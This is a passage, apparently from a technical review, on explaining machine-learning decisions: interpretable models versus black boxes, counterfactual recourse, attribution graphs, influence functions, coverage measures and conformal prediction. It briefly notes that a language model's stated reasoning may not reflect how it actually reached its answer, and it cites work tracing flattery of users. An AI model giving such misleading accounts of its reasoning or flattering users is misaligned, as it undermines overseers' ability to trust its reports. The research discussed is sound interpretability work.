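Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of black boxes with explanations attached. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the person who receives one cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs using features that the model ignores. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race carried weight, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, and Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through them. Complex models are also more prone to data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per form, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about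 73% of forms will contain an error.

The argument about imperfect copies applies more strongly to LIME, which builds a stand-in for the model, than to Shapley values. The applicant's Shapley value of 2 for short history is an exact average, and readers don't have to treat it as a copy of the model. Rudin suggests calling such numbers summaries or trends.

The case for readable models would be weaker if they were much less accurate. Rudin calls this supposed trade-off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. The argument relies on the Rashomon set, which is the set of models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Finite data often allow many different models to do almost equally well, and a large and varied set probably includes a simple one. Rudin offers this as a theory that may not hold for every dataset. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024),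 a trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) shows how every possible relationship between accuracy and interpretability can arise, so the dispute has to be settled by measurement.

Earlier studies mostly found little or no loss of performance from using interpretable models. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles were more accurate by only a limited amount. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering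 430 datasets and found that neither type of model performed consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features, though their lead narrowed over time.

The competition has become much stronger since then. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continuously updated benchmark of 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. It ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, with a default random forest fixed at 1,000. A 400-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 91%. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reprints the full leaderboard of 99 methods. The table below uses its figures, except for the win rates, which follow from the Elo formula. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error is than the listed method's, averaged over the datasets.

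| Method | Elo | Expected win rate for the EBM | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 2% | 4.4% |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 1,561 | 15% | 12.5% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees, tuned and ensembled) | 1,400 | 30% | 16.7% |
| EBM (tuned and ensembled) | 1,254 | n/a | 20.6% |
| Random forest (default) | 1,000 | 81% | 28.0% |
| Linear model (tuned and ensembled) | 988 | 82% | 33.8% |

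CatBoost, which adds up many decision trees, is roughly the kind of black box that Rudin had in mind for tabular data. It usually beats the EBM, but Elo doesn't account for the margin of each win. The gaps in the last column imply that the EBM's error is only about 5% higher than CatBoost's, but closer to 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's. Kumo-Tabular and TabICLv2 are tabular foundation models, networks pre-trained on many tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training. They did not exist when Rudin wrote, and they make the claim of equal accuracy much harder to defend.

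This kind of benchmark keeps its data fixed, so it can't test the part of Rudin's case that depends on correcting the data. On records of New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any one version of the data. Reading the models exposed errors in the records, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly.

The choice among readable models also matters more for some tasks than others. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation, clearly performed best when the target was a quantity. For yes-or-no targets, EBMs had only a slight advantage, and the other methods had no stable ranking. As *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out, additive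 models do worst when the target depends mainly on combinations of many features, because each of their terms covers at most two.

Some recent work tries to get a foundation model's accuracy from a readable rule. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, fit one linear model to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole training set. For each new case, they retrieve the training rows that TabICLv2 represents most similarly and fit a second linear model to the remaining errors on those rows. The prediction is the sum of the two linear models, so the weights describe it exactly. Across 386 evaluations, the method came within 1.1 percentage points of TabICLv2 on average, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of them. However, the weights do not explain why TabICLv2 treated those rows as similar.

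Rudin's own example for images is also only partly readable. A network classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It is about as accurate as the network its developers derived it from. A viewer can check the comparisons but cannot read the layers that produce the similarity scores.

Rudin proposes that regulators ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker version seems to fit the current evidence better, because the accuracy lost by using a readable model varies so much with the dataset and the model it is compared with.

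### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "If you had $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified." For the lender, finding one means solving

minimise cost(x, z) subject to f(z) ≤ −2 and z ∈ A(x)

where x is the applicant's file, z is an altered version, f gives the log-odds and A(x) is the set of alterations that she could really make. If f is smooth, software can instead minimise the cost plus a penalty for missing the cut-off, and follow the gradient.

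Our applicant's file can be altered in fifteen ways, and thirteen of them lead to approval. Correcting either her history or her utilisation is enough. Correcting both the delinquency and the inquiries also works, though neither is enough alone. None of these three options includes an unnecessary change, and every other route to approval contains at least one of them. If the best option is the one that changes the fewest factors, history and utilisation tie.

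The answer she gets depends on the cost function and the set A(x). She can pay down her balances, but only time will lengthen her credit history, and she cannot undo a late payment. A search without such limits might recommend that she become older or have fewer children. The constraints also have to account for side effects. If she lowers her utilisation by opening another card, the lender will see a new inquiry and a new account. A stricter search would also require the altered file to resemble those of real borrowers.

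A counterfactual provides recourse only if it describes a change that the person could really make to obtain a better decision. Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person and depends on facts outside the database. Our applicant may have savings that would clear her balances tomorrow, or she may have none and find it easier to wait two years. The lender could list all three answers and let her choose, but the list would grow quickly with more factors.

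The lender may also update its model before she reapplies, and a search for the smallest sufficient change tends to stop right at the cut-off. Suppose utilisation could take any value from 0 to 1 and the joint penalty were 4 × history × utilisation. The smallest sufficient reduction would take utilisation from 1 to 0.125, where her log-odds are exactly −2, and the lender would refuse her again if its new model were slightly stricter. To give advice that lasts, the lender would have to recommend a larger reduction that clears the cut-off by a margin.

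A counterfactual search requires only querying the model and seeing whether the output is "approve" or "refuse." With 20 yes-or-no factors, testing every change to three or fewer of them takes 1,350 queries. The applicant normally cannot run these queries herself, so the lender has to run them for her. The results show her which changes would lead to a different decision, but not how the model reached this one, because a formula, a table and a network with the same outputs have the same counterfactuals.

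### Tracing inside neural networks

To trace the path from input to decision, a researcher needs the network's parameters and activations. The researcher looks for a circuit, a set of connected parts that together perform a task.

Two small networks can produce the same sixteen scores through different internal steps. Suppose the lender's network detects the combination of a short history and high utilisation with a unit that computes max(0, history + utilisation − 1). The unit equals 1 for someone with both factors and 0 for everyone else, and the network multiplies it by 4 to get the joint penalty. Another network might add a penalty of 4 for any short history, then cancel it for people with low utilisation. It would do this by subtracting 4 times a unit that computes max(0, history − utilisation), which equals 1 only for someone with a short history and low utilisation.

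Language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between word positions, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. Researchers have worked out some circuits by examining attention heads, the parts of attention layers that move this information. An induction circuit, for example, uses two heads to continue a repeated sequence. The first head records, at each word, which word came before it. The second finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it.

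Most of the network is harder to read, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them again. It is a second network that approximates a layer's activations, a, as a sum of directions dₖ, each present with strength zₖ ≥ 0. Training minimises

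‖a − Σ zₖdₖ‖² + λ Σ zₖ

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. The resulting directions are sparse features, which differ from the model's input features. Researchers name a sparse feature by reading the passages in which it is most active, so a label such as "Texas" is a human judgement.

An autoencoder recovers what a layer represents, but not how the layer computes it. A transcoder instead learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, again with few active sparse features. Replacing every feed-forward layer with transcoders gives a replacement model. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used one to draw attribution graphs for their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each graph covers one prompt:

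1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, including how strongly each attention head drew on each earlier word.
2. Run the transcoders on the same prompt and store the difference between their output and the real layer's output as error terms. Adding these back makes the replacement model match the original exactly on this prompt.
3. Hold the attention patterns and the network's internal scaling factors at their recorded values. One sparse feature's direct effect on the input of a later one is then its activation multiplied by a fixed weight.
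4. Work backwards from the output word and discard whatever contributes little.

The graph's nodes are the words of the prompt, the active sparse features, the error terms and the candidate output words. The number on each edge is how much one node adds to or subtracts from another's input. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" through sparse features for Texas to "Austin".

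Error terms have no incoming edges, so the graph can show that an error term affected the answer but not what produced the error term. If error terms supplied 20% of the input at each of three successive steps, only about half of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the words of the prompt. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why an attention head drew on that word.

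The graph also omits inactive parts of the network. In the second loan network, the cancelling unit is 0 for our applicant, so her graph would show short history adding 4 and utilisation adding nothing, even though lower utilisation would have removed the whole penalty.

Activation patching can reveal such parts. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one activation from the second run into the first, and records how the output changes. Copying the cancelling unit's value from an otherwise identical applicant with low utilisation lowers our applicant's log-odds from 1.5 to −2.5. The result depends on the second input, much as an attribution depends on its reference. Anthropic's researchers did something similar with the Dallas prompt. They substituted in sparse features that represent California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Response tests use this kind of intervention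 to score whole circuits.

The method is laborious and often fails. The Anthropic team reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and thought that a faithful description of the whole model would need an overwhelmingly large graph. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues add in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that a sparse feature can help reconstruct an activation without being a causal unit of the computation. Building a graph also requires the model's parameters and enough computing power to train the transcoders, so most people outside the company that built the model can't do it.

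### Stated reasoning and language models built to be read

Language models can also write out their reasoning, and reading it requires only the text, although some vendors show users a summary instead. This reasoning resembles a decision path, with ordered steps that end in the answer. The resemblance is partly justified, because a language model generates text piece by piece, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next piece. Suppose the lender asked a language model to score our applicant, and it wrote "−8 + 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 1.5, which is above −2" before "refuse". The written total was available to the computation that produced the decision, and the model may have needed it.

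But the model may also have produced its answer without using the written calculation. The applicant's file is still part of the input, so the refusal could come directly from her postcode. Training rewards text that people or scoring programs rate highly, and a tidy calculation can earn a high rating whether or not the answer depends on it. The text also omits the activations behind each word. Reasons given after the answer cannot have influenced it. Madsen and colleagues likewise warn that stated reasoning may be plausible without being tied to the computation. Known-answer tests measure how often the two diverge.

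Their alternative is to build the explanation into the model. They work at a company called Guide Labs, where they trained Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Just before the output layer, it expresses its internal state as a sum of concepts plus a remainder. The score for each possible next word y is then also a sum:

score(y) = Σ cₖ (eₖ · W_y) + r · W_y

Here cₖ is the strength of concept k, eₖ is its direction, r is the remainder and W_y holds the output weights for the word y. The team built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. The model was trained to fill in masked words, so masking a word to measure its influence creates the kind of input the model was trained on. This avoids one of the main difficulties with absent features.

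Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models, but those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of readability. The team made a cleaner comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept module on equal amounts of computing power. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow as computing power increased a thousandfold. Larger models also relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder.

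The sum is exact only for the steps after the model has computed the concepts. The concept module holds 4% of the parameters and computes the concepts from the state of an otherwise ordinary transformer. A reader can see that a concept raised a word's score, but she would still have to trace the transformer to learn why the model found that concept in the text.

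## How a decision is connected to the training data

When we trace a path through a model, we take its parameters as given. But the lender's penalty of 4 for a short history combined with high utilisation came from the records of past borrowers. An auditor might want to know which of those borrowers pushed our applicant's score up or down. Methods that estimate this influence are called training-data attribution methods. She might also want to know whether the records included anyone like our applicant, which is a question about coverage. Every score has influential training cases, even when the applicant is unlike anyone in the data, so identifying those cases does not answer the question about coverage.

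Suppose this time that the lender fitted its formula to 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 1,200 had short histories and 1,500 had high utilisation. Only 12 had both, although about 180 would be expected if the two factors were unrelated (10,000 × 0.12 × 0.15). All 12 also had a delinquency, and none had many recent inquiries. Three defaulted and nine repaid, so their log-odds of default were ln(3/9), or −1.1. The formula gives log-odds of −5 for a delinquency alone, so the lender estimated a joint penalty of 3.9 from these 12 borrowers and rounded it to 4.

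No feature attribution would reveal this, because the calculation uses only the finished formula, the applicant and the reference.

### The influence function

The lender could measure a past borrower's influence directly by deleting that person's row, fitting the formula again and comparing our applicant's two scores. Doing this for every past borrower would take 10,000 fits. The influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimates the change in score without refitting. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

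Training chooses the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) × Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

where L measures how badly the model fits training case zᵢ. At the minimum the gradient ∇R(θ̂) is zero. Now give one case z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The minimum moves by a small amount Δ, and the gradient must be zero at the new minimum too. To a first approximation,

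0 ≈ ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The first term is zero, so

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Each case has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. If f is the output to be explained, such as an applicant's log-odds, then removing z changes it by about

(1/n) × ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

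The last factor is the pull that the removed case exerted on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a parameter change, which is larger in directions that the other training cases constrain only weakly. The first gradient converts the parameter change into a change in the output.

The formula is easy to check on a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to the numbers 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10 with the loss ½(z − θ)² for each number z. The best θ is the mean, 5. The gradient for the 10 is 5 − 10 = −5, and the second derivative is 1, so the formula gives a change in the mean of (1/5) × 1 × (−5) = −1.0 when the 10 is removed. The four remaining numbers actually have a mean of 3.75, a change of −1.25.

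The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all five cases, although removing a case also removes its share of the curvature. Dividing the estimate by 1 − 1/5 corrects this exactly. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) gives the corresponding correction for logistic regression, which replaces 1/5 with the case's leverage, a measure of how much the case's fitted value depends on the case itself. In a large dataset most cases have a leverage close to zero, so the correction hardly matters for them.

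Removing a single borrower from the training data does matter if that borrower is one of the 12 behind the joint penalty. With the rest of the formula fixed, the influence function predicts that removing one of the three defaulters would lower our applicant's log-odds of default by 0.33, and that removing one of the nine who repaid would raise them by 0.11. Refitting without a defaulter lowers them by 0.41. Each of the 12 has a leverage of 1/12, far more than a typical row among 10,000, so the approximation is least accurate where there are the fewest training examples.

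A more serious limit is that a list of influential borrowers doesn't measure how much evidence supports a score. The 12 predicted changes, three of −0.33 and nine of +0.11, sum to zero, so the influence function predicts that deleting all 12 borrowers would leave the penalty unchanged. In fact, the lender would have no data from which to estimate it. The predicted changes cancel because the pulls on a parameter must balance at the minimum of the training loss. The prediction is wrong because the influence function describes only small changes around the fitted model.

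Large individual influences can still be a sign of a problem in the training data. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether they would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four had been. The retrained model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these children, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The problem was hard to see from the model's weights, because 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child.

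A training example can influence a decision about a case it does not resemble. Koh and Liang also trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish. In one, which compares images roughly pixel by pixel, training images had less influence the further they were from the test image. In the other, built on a deep network, some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were photographs of dogs, which a search for similar images would have missed.

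### Why the formula fails in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients meets both conditions, and there the estimates match refitting closely. Deep networks usually meet neither, and retraining tests often find a poor match. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts:

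1. A network has many minima. Retraining from scratch may end at a different one, whereas the formula describes a small move from the current parameters.
2. The Hessian may have no inverse, so software adds a constant λ to its diagonal. This has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the current parameters.
3. Developers often stop training early. A retrained network may differ simply because it trained for longer.
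4. The formula is a straight-line approximation to a curved response.
5. Software solves the equations involving the Hessian only approximately.

The first three causes accounted for most of the mismatch in every network that Bae and colleagues examined. They conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question, which is roughly how the trained network would change if it had to fit one case less well while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current values. This is a reasonable defence when a developer wants to find mislabelled data, but it would be less useful to an applicant who wants to know whether the lender would have approved her if a certain record had never been in the training data.

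Chance adds to the difficulty because a network starts from random parameters and receives its training cases in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. According to *f-INE* (2025), the scores from three common attribution methods vary significantly when only the order of the training data changes. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating how a case affects the whole range of models that training might have produced. In one example, removing a case barely changes the average prediction but makes the predictions much more variable. For a person affected by a deployed model, though, the run that produced it may matter more than other possible runs.

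### Influence in large models

The most direct alternative to the formula is to train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a regression that predicts the output from which cases each subset included. Park and colleagues treat this as the standard for accuracy, but note that it may require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. Retraining takes a lot of computing even when researchers use it only to check another method's answers. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, such checks took about 5,700 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs).

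The formula avoids retraining, but it uses the Hessian, which has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. With a million parameters, the Hessian has 10¹² entries. Koh and Liang solve for H⁻¹∇f without writing out the full matrix. They do this once per output, using repeated products of the Hessian with a vector, and then multiply the result by each training case's gradient. This is still slow on a large language model because the solver may need thousands of steps.

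K-FAC approximates the curvature matrix by treating the network's layers as unrelated to one another. Within each layer, it assumes that the incoming activations are statistically independent of the gradients at the layer's output. The layer's block of the matrix then factors into two small matrices, one for inputs and one for outputs, which can be inverted separately to give the block's inverse. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces 10¹² entries with two million. A refinement, EK-FAC, remeasures the curvature of the loss along each direction that K-FAC identifies.

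Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to estimate influence in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence was spread over many training passages, which counts against the idea that typical outputs repeat a handful of memorised texts. However, they could search only a fraction of the training text, and they computed influence only for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Later stages do much to shape how an assistant behaves.

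**Gradient projection.** The gradients themselves are also a burden. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one training case's gradient takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Multiplying it by a random matrix can shrink it to, say, 4,096 numbers, or 8 kilobytes, while roughly preserving the products between gradients that an influence score needs. Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, treats the network as a logistic regression whose features are these shrunken gradients. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) writes the scores as

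φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

Here φ(z) is the projected gradient of the output, Φ stacks the projected gradients of the training cases, and ΦᵀΦ is used in place of the Hessian. Q weights each training case by 1 minus the model's probability for the correct answer. Projection loses some information, and TRAK averages over several trained models to reduce the noise.

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe software that chooses the most efficient way to store and compare gradients for each layer. They used four GPUs to run three attribution methods on a model with 110 billion parameters. Each run scored about 260,000 training tokens (512 sequences of 512 tokens), while a large model's pretraining text can contain trillions. The amount of training text therefore remains an obstacle, although model size is less of one than it was in 2023.

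**Following the training run.** Some methods avoid the assumption of a finished minimum by tracking a case's effect through training. TracIn, one of the simplest, multiplies the training case's gradient by the test case's gradient at several saved checkpoints and adds up the results, each weighted by the step size. It ignores what later training does to an earlier effect. Unrolled differentiation includes this. If r is the effect on the parameters of removing case z, each training step updates it to

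(I − ηH) r + (η/B) ∇L(z, θ)

where η is the step size, B is the number of cases in the step, H is their average curvature, and the second term appears only if z is among them. So earlier effects usually fade and new ones join them. In the example of the five numbers, if θ is already 5 and each step uses all five with η = 0.5, the effect of removing the 10 is −0.5 after one step, −0.75 after two and −0.875 after three. It approaches −1.0, the influence function's answer. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a more general version of this convergence for long training runs, without assuming that the loss has a single minimum.

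Methods that follow the training run tend to be more accurate than the influence function. Liu and colleagues found that estimates from one such method agreed well with the results of rerunning GPT-2's training with single sequences left out. But these methods require much more computation and a record of the run, which an outside auditor seldom has.

The influence formula gives the same result, up to sign conventions, if the training case and the test case swap places, because the Hessian is symmetric. In *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) proposed using this symmetry. Instead of estimating how each training case affects the output, they train the model a little further on the output and see how its loss on each training case changes. Computing gradients, the step that takes the most computation, is then needed for one output instead of the whole training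 set. For logistic regression, the two directions had a correlation above 0.96 when measured by actual retraining. For small image networks, the correlation was above 0.85, but only for groups of training images, because noise hid the effects of single images.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues extended the method to free-form text in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026). They make two copies of the model, train one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely, and rank every training passage by the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. When they prompted a small model with "Ancient Rome.", it wrote a sentence containing the words "centered on the city of Rome", which also appeared in the top-ranked training passage. Because the score ignores the sign of the difference, it cannot show whether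 a passage made the output more or less likely. The method also requires two passes over the whole training text for every output, which the researchers consider impractical for industrial models; their own models were trained on at most 230 million tokens.

A ranking for a single output tends to place passages that share its wording near the top. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the output with a direction in the model's activations that represents a broader trait, such as flattery of the user. A simplified version, which only checks how strongly each training example activates that direction, was about 20 times as fast as an ordinary influence function. Someone has to choose the trait first, so this approach suits a developer investigating a known fault better than a user who wants to know where one answer came from. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven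 and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. For outputs that depended on those sentences, the top examples in an ordinary ranking were often relevant but did not contain the construction or fact.

### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is the number of past borrowers with each combination of factors. The lender's four factors have sixteen combinations, and a table of the counts would show 12 borrowers with a short history, high utilisation and a delinquency, and none with all four factors. Our applicant's score therefore depends on a small sample and an untested assumption. The formula adds 2.5 for many inquiries regardless of what else is in the file, but there are no past borrowers with all four factors to test whether that is right for someone who has the other three.

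The count can also be used to estimate the uncertainty roughly. With the rest of the formula fixed, a standard 95% interval for the joint penalty runs from about 2.6 to 5.2. Our applicant's risk of default could therefore range from 52% to 94%, and the lender would refuse her at either end. For a borrower with the same record but few inquiries, the log-odds would range from −2.4 to 0.2. The cut-off is −2, so the training data contain too few cases to settle whether the formula should approve or refuse that borrower.

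Counting rows can overstate the evidence when the outcome is rare. The formula gives a borrower with none of the four factors a default risk of about 0.03%, so 5,000 such borrowers would include only one or two defaults. Counting combinations becomes less useful as the number of features grows. With twenty yes-or-no factors, there are roughly a million combinations, and nearly all of them would have no rows in a file of 10,000. An auditor can still count the 190 pairs of factors, but might then miss a gap that involves three.

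**Distance and density.** With many features, or continuous ones such as income, an auditor can measure how far a case lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data and compare this with the usual distance between training cases. The result depends on the distance measure. If distance is the number of factors on which two borrowers differ, our applicant is one step from the 12 borrowers, but also one step from anyone with a short history, a delinquency and many inquiries but low utilisation, whom the formula would approve. For images, distance between pixels means little, so software usually compares a network's internal activations. If the network has learned to ignore some detail, an image that is strange only in that detail will then lie close to familiar ones.

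A density estimate summarises how much training data lies around a new case. A kernel density estimate, for instance, places a small bump on every training case and adds up the heights of the bumps at the new one. This needs enormous amounts of data when there are many features, and neural networks that estimate density can be badly wrong. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher density to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to photographs of the kind they were trained on.

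**Out-of-distribution scores** are numbers meant to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Some use distance or density, and others use the model's own output, such as the probability of its top answer. A developer typically sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar test cases pass, so the detector flags one familiar case in twenty as unfamiliar. Scores based on the model's confidence are the weakest guide to coverage. The confidence of the lender's formula rises as penalties accumulate, so it gives our applicant 82% even though nobody in the training data had her combination of factors.

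Chemists, who use statistical models to predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure, have a long-standing convention for this problem. In 2004, OECD member countries agreed that a model used for regulation should have "a defined domain of applicability". The developer states in advance which molecules the model is for, and a prediction outside that domain comes with a warning or is disregarded.

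The crudest domain is a box that accepts any molecule whose measurements all lie within the ranges in the training data. A box for the lender's four factors would accept our applicant, because each factor is common on its own and a box cannot detect an empty corner. Many chemists use leverage instead, the same quantity that corrects the influence function. For a linear model it is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

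where x is the new case and X is the table of training cases. A common rule gives a warning when h exceeds 3p/n, for p fitted coefficients and n training cases. Treated as a linear model, the lender's formula has four coefficients, including the constant, so the limit is 0.0012. Our applicant's leverage is slightly more than 1/12, about 70 times the limit. The warning depends on X having a column for the joint factor, so leverage can miss a gap in a combination that the model leaves out.

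All these measures concern the inputs, so hundreds of similar borrowers would still be a poor guide if the lender had recorded their repayments wrongly or if the economy had changed since.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach and attaches a set of possible answers to each prediction. Suppose a hospital has a model that gives probabilities for three diagnoses from a chest X-ray, and wants sets that contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time:

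1. Set aside 999 X-rays with known diagnoses that the model did not train on.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. In general, for n cases and a permitted error rate α, this is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

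If the threshold is 0.70, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30. For a patient with probabilities of 0.55 for healthy, 0.35 for pneumonia and 0.10 for tuberculosis, the set would contain healthy and pneumonia.

The guarantee is that

P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, as long as the new case and the set-aside cases are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. A bad model still meets the guarantee, but its prediction sets are larger. If the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat a different population, the cases are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds.

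In this literature, "coverage" means the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. A model can have this kind of coverage without having training-data coverage. If a lender's sets were wrong for all 12 borrowers with a short history and high utilisation, coverage across 10,000 borrowers would fall by at most 0.12 percentage points. The 90% is an average over cases, and mathematical results limit how far anyone can turn it into a guarantee for an individual.

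The lender could instead require 90% coverage within the group by setting the threshold from that group alone. This links the two kinds of coverage, because the number of cases in the group then limits what its prediction sets can exclude. If the lender set aside half its data, it would have about six of the 12 borrowers for setting the threshold. The threshold would be the seventh smallest of six scores, which does not exist, so the set would have to include both "repays" and "defaults". At 90%, a group needs at least nine set-aside cases before its sets can exclude either outcome.

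### Searching a language model's training text

A language model's training cases are stretches of text, which can be searched for directly if the training corpus is open. The usual index is a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list. A program can find the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 40 comparisons for each, even in a corpus of a trillion tokens. Their places in the list then give the number of occurrences.

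The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes the training data of its OLMo models, released a tool called OLMoTrace in 2025. To explain an answer, the tool looks for the longest passages of the answer that occur word for word in that data, discards short and common phrases, and shows the documents that contain the rest.

A long and unusual match is good evidence that the text was in the training data. It is weaker evidence of influence, since the model might have produced the same sentence without that document. Exact search also misses paraphrases and translations, some of which keyword search methods such as BM25 catch. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It found a relevant article for the "Ancient Rome" output too, with a small fraction of the computation the reverse method needed. Other software compares numerical representations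 of meaning, which finds more distant paraphrases but also returns passages that merely share a topic.

Corpus search can measure coverage as well. Sindlinger and colleagues took 7,731 facts that link two entities, such as a city and its country, and counted how often both appeared in the same sentence. In a sample of 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, only 601 of the facts had ten or more such sentences. In English Wikipedia, which is slightly smaller at 4.8 billion tokens, 3,221 facts did, so the size of a corpus is a poor guide to what it covers. The counts are approximate because a sentence can mention Paris and France without saying that Paris is the capital of France.

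Most leading language models have closed training corpora, so outsiders cannot count how often a fact appeared in them. Outsiders also cannot compute influence scores, even if they have the model's parameters, because the formula requires the training cases too. They can search the public web, but a page there may not have been in the training data, which may also include licensed books or private conversations that are not on the web. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, it probably trained on that text or a copy. Statistical tests for whether a given document was in the data are often unreliable for large models that processed each text only once or twice. Some disclosure laws require a summary of data sources, but outsiders cannot use a summary to search the data for a particular passage.

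Showing that something was missing from the training data is even harder. An outsider who suspects that a medical chatbot's training data contained nothing about a rare disease in children can show that the chatbot answers questions about it badly, but the data could also have been plentiful and the model could have learned it poorly. Only someone with access to the training data can tell which happened, and if the model was trained in several stages, they would have to search the data from every stage.

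## What mathematical proofs show about the limits of explanations

Even an auditor who can see a whole model and all of its training data faces limits. Researchers have proved that some properties people want from explanations cannot all hold at once, and that some guarantees are impossible however much data there is.

Most of these theorems show only that, under certain conditions, a method fails for at least one model or population of cases, so the conditions matter as much as the conclusion.

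### What an attribution reveals about changing a feature

A feature's attribution for one case may be no help at all in predicting whether raising that feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for methods that are both complete and linear, such as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients.

A model with a single feature is enough to show why. Let the feature x range from −1 to 1, with a reference distribution that is uniform over that range, and consider the case x = 0.1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's output at 0.1 minus its average output over the range.

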